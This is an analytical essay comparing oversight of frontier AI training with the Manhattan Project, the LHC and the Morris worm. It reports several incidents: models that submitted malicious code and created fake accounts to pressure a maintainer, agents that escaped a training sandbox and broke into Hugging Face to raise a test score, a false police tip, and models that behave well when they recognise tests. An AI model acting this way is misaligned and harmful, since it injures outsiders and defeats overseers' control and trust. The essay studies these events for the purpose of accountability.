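In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models, was evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said in October that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

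The institute then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much they had improved. This case is awkward for people who want public authorities to review frontier models, because a reviewer has to run a model to learn what it can do, and can put outsiders at risk in the process just as a company can.

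Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted very little time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it took the pattern more seriously than the individual cases.

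Nobody knows how many incidents of this kind there have been. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which also reviewed Anthropic's risk report that October, had documented dozens across all the major AI companies by the end of July. METR wants companies to log every case and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Even a complete log would include only the incidents that someone noticed, and several of the incidents described above went unnoticed or unreported for weeks or months.

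### How much the worm has in common with the agents

Testing alone can expose outsiders to harm. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never going to be a product. Neither Hugging Face nor the owners of the computers infected by Morris's worm had a say in the experiments, yet they did much of the work of stopping the damage. The experimenters' warnings came too late to help them. Morris's message got stuck in a network that his worm had clogged, and OpenAI's security alert went off eight days after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

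The most important difference is that Morris sent his worm into other people's computers on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. That makes Morris's decision worse. But he was a student working alone, while OpenAI had a security team, a great deal of money and nearly two months of warning signs, so it is fair to expect more care from the company.

OpenAI also had a better reason for its experiment than Morris did, since a worm wasn't needed to show that the internet of 1988 was insecure. Even so, calling the result a warning shot comes close to the argument from Morris's supporters that Cornell's commission rejected. The world may well have learned something from the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face hadn't consented to it.

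Morris's worm followed fixed instructions, so it would have behaved much the same on an isolated network as on the internet. An AI agent chooses its own methods, and nobody at OpenAI wrote a plan for attacking Hugging Face. Agents built on the same model also behaved differently from one another. Of the roughly 1,200 that used the message board, about 500 did not join the attack, and some of those refused because they judged it unethical. Others wrote that it was probably unauthorised but carried on. An agent's good behaviour in one trial is therefore much weaker evidence of how it will behave in the next than a worm's would be.

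Agents are also harder to isolate. Morris could have contained his worm by unplugging a cable. An agent often needs access to other software to be useful, even in a test, and each connection gives it a possible way out. Companies also run such tests repeatedly, while Morris launched his worm once. If one run in 10,000 reached an outsider, a developer carrying out 100,000 runs a year would expect about ten incidents annually.

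The harm in 2026 was small compared with 1988. Even on the lowest estimate, the Morris worm disrupted more than 1% of all computers on the internet, while the agents affected a limited number of organisations and, as far as anyone has reported, injured no one. This fits the defenders' argument about learning from weaker systems. But the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a better test score, and, as with the worm, the damage stayed limited largely because of the software's goal and only partly because people could contain it.

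These incidents undermine the common reassurance that a model can't hurt the public while it is still in the laboratory. They don't show that frontier training could kill everyone. Breaking into a company's servers is very far from causing human extinction, and the incidents provide little evidence about how likely a model is to go that far.

### California sues OpenAI

The law was no better prepared for the agents than it had been for the worm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's recently passed frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental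 model in July, but the case was unusual because the company hadn't released the model.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses the company of developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards (The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*) and of making deceptive claims about safety. It also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance is traditionally something that endangers or obstructs the community, such as a factory that poisons a river. The concept fits the critics' complaint quite well because it protects neighbours who never dealt with the factory.

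Bonta can't simply rely on the ruling against Morris, because Morris deliberately entered other people's computers, and nobody seems to have shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's. In the suit, Bonta argues instead that the attack was foreseeable, given how the company tested its models. According to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), he called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and refused to let the company "pass off the blame to machines".

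Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. Fortune had reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, so he is either including unpublished cases or counting differently. OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it has improved safety since the summer.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The best evidence that the attack was foreseeable is OpenAI's timeline, which shows agents on the internet in May, and again in July after the company thought it had fixed the problem. OpenAI can answer that it had tested its isolated environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. But a developer can expect that some restriction might fail without knowing which one, especially when it is testing how well a model finds such flaws.

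If California wins, the suit will extend responsibility to a stage of AI development that most rules don't cover. Developers will then have a strong reason to contain their tests better and watch them more closely, though they still won't need anyone's permission to start one.

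## How the review of frontier training compares with the precedents

A developer can start a frontier training run without anyone's permission. The developer does check the model, and some of the checks are now fairly thorough, but nearly all of them happen after training.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is now in its third version. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework that September. All three share a basic design. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it.

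### Before the run starts

This design has little effect on the decision to train, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Managers decide how much computing power to use, and researchers forecast the model's average prediction score from smaller models. The company can also ask whether it is ready to protect the parameters from theft and to contain the agents it is about to train. Its own executives judge the answers, and in practice only they can call off the run.

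Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of how much of a safety argument could be ready before a training run. Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals that affect everything a model does, and gives four supporting arguments. Two of them, its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, use evidence that a company could collect before a run. The third concerns the training these models went through, which a company can plan but not fully predict. The fourth is an assessment of the finished models. Most of the remaining argument, about hidden abilities, known misbehaviour and monitoring, also concerns models that already existed.

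### During training

Developers test partly trained versions of a model, and OpenAI has an unusually strict rule for this stage. Its framework sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs extra safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create entirely new ways of doing severe harm, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development if a model reaches that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

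That is a real limit on training, but it depends on OpenAI noticing and deciding that a model has reached the Critical level. In May 2026 its agents got onto the internet during a training run, and the leaders who dealt with the problem in July didn't know what another team had seen. Sam Altman later said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can stop training when it wants to, but OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers.

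### Before employees start using the model

Anthropic's August report describes a review that the company conducts before internal use. Google DeepMind asks for a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has crossed one of its thresholds. It also asks for one before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research. At both companies, employees conduct the review and other employees decide how to respond.

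Outsiders have had some access to this stage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies took part voluntarily. The review covered one month and ended on 16 March, eight weeks before OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another.

A company may also apply weaker safeguards to its own staff and contractors than to its customers. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological-weapons work in May 2025, but it ran 133 million chats with contractors without those filters, a practice that lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release, so a rule that applied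 only at release would not cover it.

### Before release

Most of the testing happens at this point, and outside evaluators sometimes take part. In June 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR (2026) judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities because it lacked hard enough tasks.

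METR's review of the next version, Mythos 5.1, was a useful second opinion but fell far short of an inspection. METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top.

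METR can't block a release either. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. These people can refuse a release, and developers have held models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But each framework also lets the company change its mind. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind writes that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

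Anthropic has loosened its policy too. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained in October that the third version abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Dario Amodei's reply, in which he defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company in a fast-moving field does need some flexibility, but a rule it can rewrite when following it becomes expensive protects outsiders much less than the wording suggests.

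### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

The most searching published review of a frontier developer's safety argument is probably *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October in response to Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", covering its models up to 15 July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

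They were much harsher about the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. They came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples it had left out of the public version.

METR has reached this kind of split verdict before. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, and accepted it only because of what people had since learned about the model. In November it agreed that the July models posed a low risk of this kind, but thought they might already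 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Limits on access and publication affect how far outsiders can rely on these verdicts. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR saw much more for its November work, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its overall conclusions, but readers have no way to look for mistakes as Plaga did with the LHC papers.

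Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The point about social ties is fair, and METR had disclosed them. But an evaluator that had lost its independence probably wouldn't have published "far from adequate" about a company that could have vetoed the review. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report on METR's access to Anthropic, says that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. But even these six can only report what they find, and can't stop a training run.

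### A delay of six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security for its parameters than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

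Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is the clearest public case of a frontier developer finding that it wasn't ready and waiting before the run instead of after it. Anthropic alone made the decision. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to further training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both are guessing, because no outsider has published a check. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

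Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's research continued while the pretraining run waited. Amodei was comparing the delay with a company's lead, while Lifland was considering when anyone would build a dangerous model. Six weeks may use up a good part of a company's lead without changing that date much. The delay can still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its security, which was the stated purpose.

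Amodei (2026) doesn't want to go much further alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since developers can change the odds by taking more care. That is true, but it makes an outside check more important, because everyone's risk then depends on how careful a few companies are.

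### What law and agreement require

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that frontier models easily exceed. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and it can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

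Because a developer plans its computing budget in advance, the Commission may hear about a run before it finishes or even begins. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Commission's strongest powers concern models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to a model that a company trains in California and uses only internally.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model at release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and most other rules require less information about internal use. The maximum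 penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

SB 53 enforces each company's own promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy. Calvin complained that this document contains no binding provisions on internal use, and Amodei again defended it as a matter of flexibility.

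New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, although it gives a company only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it doesn't yet bind anyone. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden a company to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but even that ban would not have applied to training.

Federal legislation has largely stalled, though it may move once Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord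 creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

None of these four measures requires a developer to get approval before training. In the November essay, Amodei proposes requiring companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and letting the government block either step if the danger to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects contested decisions because nobody yet has a reliable way to assess the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to set stricter rules and that following the rules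 shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

The proposal would bring frontier training closer to the public review that some critics want. But Anthropic's lobbying hasn't consistently supported such review. According to Calvin, a draft bill the company had shared with Congress earlier in the autumn would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a model's development. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

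### Frontier training beside the three precedents

| | Ignition calculation | Large Hadron Collider | Morris worm | Frontier training, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing of review** | Before the first test, though the surviving report came a year later | Before start-up | No review | Mostly after training, before internal use or release |
| **Reviewers' independence** | Low: they were building the bomb | Mixed: mostly CERN physicists, with outside physicists checking | No reviewers | Low to mixed: company staff, plus outsiders whom the company invites |
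| **Kind of argument** | A bound: the bomb had far too little energy | Bounds from theory and from natural collisions | None | Tests of the finished model, and judgement |
| **Publication** | Secret at the time | In full, before start-up | None | Partial, often with redactions |
| **Power to stop** | The project's leaders and the US government | CERN's management and member states | Morris, until he launched it | The company; regulators mainly once a model is on sale |
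| **Who bore the risk** | Everyone | Everyone | Owners of connected computers | Everyone, in the worst case |
| **Who authorised it** | The US government, probably unaware of this risk | European governments, before anyone raised the black-hole risk | Morris alone | The company's executives |

Frontier training is not the worst case in every row. METR has published sharper criticism of Anthropic than anyone could have published about the Manhattan Project. It has also seen confidential evidence, which CERN's critics never had to ask for because CERN had published its case. Authorisation was poor in all four cases. Frontier training differs from the two physics experiments in the timing of its review and the kind of argument the review relies on.

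#### Timing

The physicists could do their review before the experiment because they knew in advance which quantities were dangerous. Bethe needed to know how much energy a bomb would release, and he could calculate that on paper. A developer learns what its model can do by training it, so a large part of the review has to come later. In this respect the developer is closer to Morris, who also learned how his program behaved by running it.

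But some of the delay is a choice. Before a run, a reviewer could examine a company's security, its containment and its rule for when to stop, without knowing anything about the finished model. Anthropic evidently thought this was possible when it postponed its own run. OpenAI's agents got out during training through weaknesses in the computers around them, and an inspector might have found at least some of those weaknesses in advance. An inspection could show that a company isn't ready to start a run, though it couldn't show that the resulting model will be harmless.

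#### Kind of argument

METR thought the risk was low mainly because it judged the July models too weak to cause a catastrophe, just as Bethe had argued that the bomb was too weak to ignite the air. In principle this is the best kind of safety argument, since it doesn't depend on the model's goals.

The bomb had a safety margin of a factor of about 100 million. For AI, nobody has a unit for measuring that margin, and METR's hardest tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a period of months. The bomb also didn't get stronger between the calculation and the test,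 whereas a frontier training run is meant to make the model more capable, which reduces whatever margin is left.

If a model's weakness is no longer a sufficient reason to consider it safe, its developer has to argue that it is well behaved or well contained. Those arguments are much less certain, as Anthropic's wording shows. In the headings of its August report, Anthropic describes undetected misalignment as "somewhat unlikely" on two of its four lines of evidence, and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude is the family of models being assessed. Claude may well have found real errors, but its opinion can't count for much where the doubt is about Claude. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these honest descriptions of the evidence, but they express far less certainty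 than physicists did about the LHC.

### Can AI be tested in steps?

Defenders reply, with good reason, that it is unfair to demand a proof like Bethe's, because a series of small experiments can replace one large calculation. A fission bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium to explode at all, so the physicists couldn't start with a tiny one and work up, and had to be right the first time. An AI developer can train a slightly stronger model than the last, test it, and stop if it finds something alarming.

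Most engineering works this way, and the limited damage from the 2026 incidents gives the defence some support. CERN also raised the LHC's energy in stages, but it had published its safety argument before the first stage, so the stages added to the review rather than replacing it.

Like gradual release, testing in steps works only if developers wait to learn from each step, and at present the steps come too quickly for that. The August risk report covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, and METR's review of its section on misalignment appeared 97 days later. By then METR had published its summary of tests on the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A review that takes as long as it did then therefore falls twice as far behind.

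A waiting period would help. Amodei suggests that the law should make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland calculates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. A wait would also give evaluators time to examine the new model before it helps develop the next one. It wouldn't necessarily stop the company from starting another training run in the meantime.

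The steps also have to be small compared with the remaining margin. Suppose, artificially, that ability could be measured on a single scale, that today's model is 100 times too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that each generation is three times as strong as the last. The fifth generation after it would be strong enough to cause one. If the testers had overestimated the margin by a factor of ten, the third would be strong enough, while they still thought they had two generations to go. The same error in the ignition calculation would have left a margin of ten million. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

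Even if developers increase capability in small steps, earlier tests can't reproduce the change from a model that couldn't cause a catastrophe if it tried to one that could. Good behaviour before that point is some evidence of good behaviour after it, but a model that recognises tests might behave well in them for as long as misbehaving would fail. Before training a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, a developer would need evidence that its containment would hold even if the model tried to escape.
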